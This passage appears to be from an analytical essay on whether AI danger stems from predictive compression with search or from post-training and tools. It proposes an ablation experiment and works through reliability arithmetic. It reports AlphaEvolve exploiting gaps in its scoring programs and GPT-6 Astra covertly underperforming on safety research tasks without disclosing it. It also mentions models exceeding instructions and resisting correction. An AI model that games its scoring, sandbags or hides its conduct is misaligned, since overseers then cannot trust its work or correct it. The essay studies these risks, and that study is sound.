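All the systems in these cases had more than compression and search. Their developers had post-trained them, partly with rewards for completing tasks, and had given the agents tools such as web access and the ability to run programs. The cases therefore show that this combination can be dangerous, but not that a predictive model with search would have been dangerous without the post-training and tools.

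Post-training could matter a lot on long tasks even if it taught the model nothing new. Suppose a task has 200 steps that must all go right, and no verifier can check the work until the end. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would need about 1.4 billion attempts to succeed once. If post-training raised its reliability to 99% per step, it would need seven or eight. Both systems are compressors with search, but only the post-trained one could practically do the task. With a check after every step, the base model would need only about 220 step attempts, so how dangerous a compressor with search is in practice also depends on how good the verifier is.

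A useful experiment would start with one base model and separately vary whether it has post-training, search with a verifier, and tools, which makes eight versions. Researchers would give each version the same computing budget and the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, such as finding flaws planted in software. If the base model with search came close to the full system, compression and search would be enough for that kind of misuse. If it needed a thousand times as many attempts, post-training would be worth about ten bits. Repeating the experiment with base models that compress text better or worse would show how much the compression contributes.

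Loss of control needs a separate measurement, such as how often each version exceeds its instructions when that would help it finish. Search alone can produce a mild form of this, since AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its scoring programs without any goal beyond the score. Whether a system hides what it is doing or resists correction may depend much more on its training than on search.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is a partial comparison of this kind. It reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks described as research to make models more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the behaviour came at least partly from post-training,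 not from prediction alone. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Outside researchers can't run the full comparison on the models that matter most, because it requires the base versions, which the leading companies mostly don't release.
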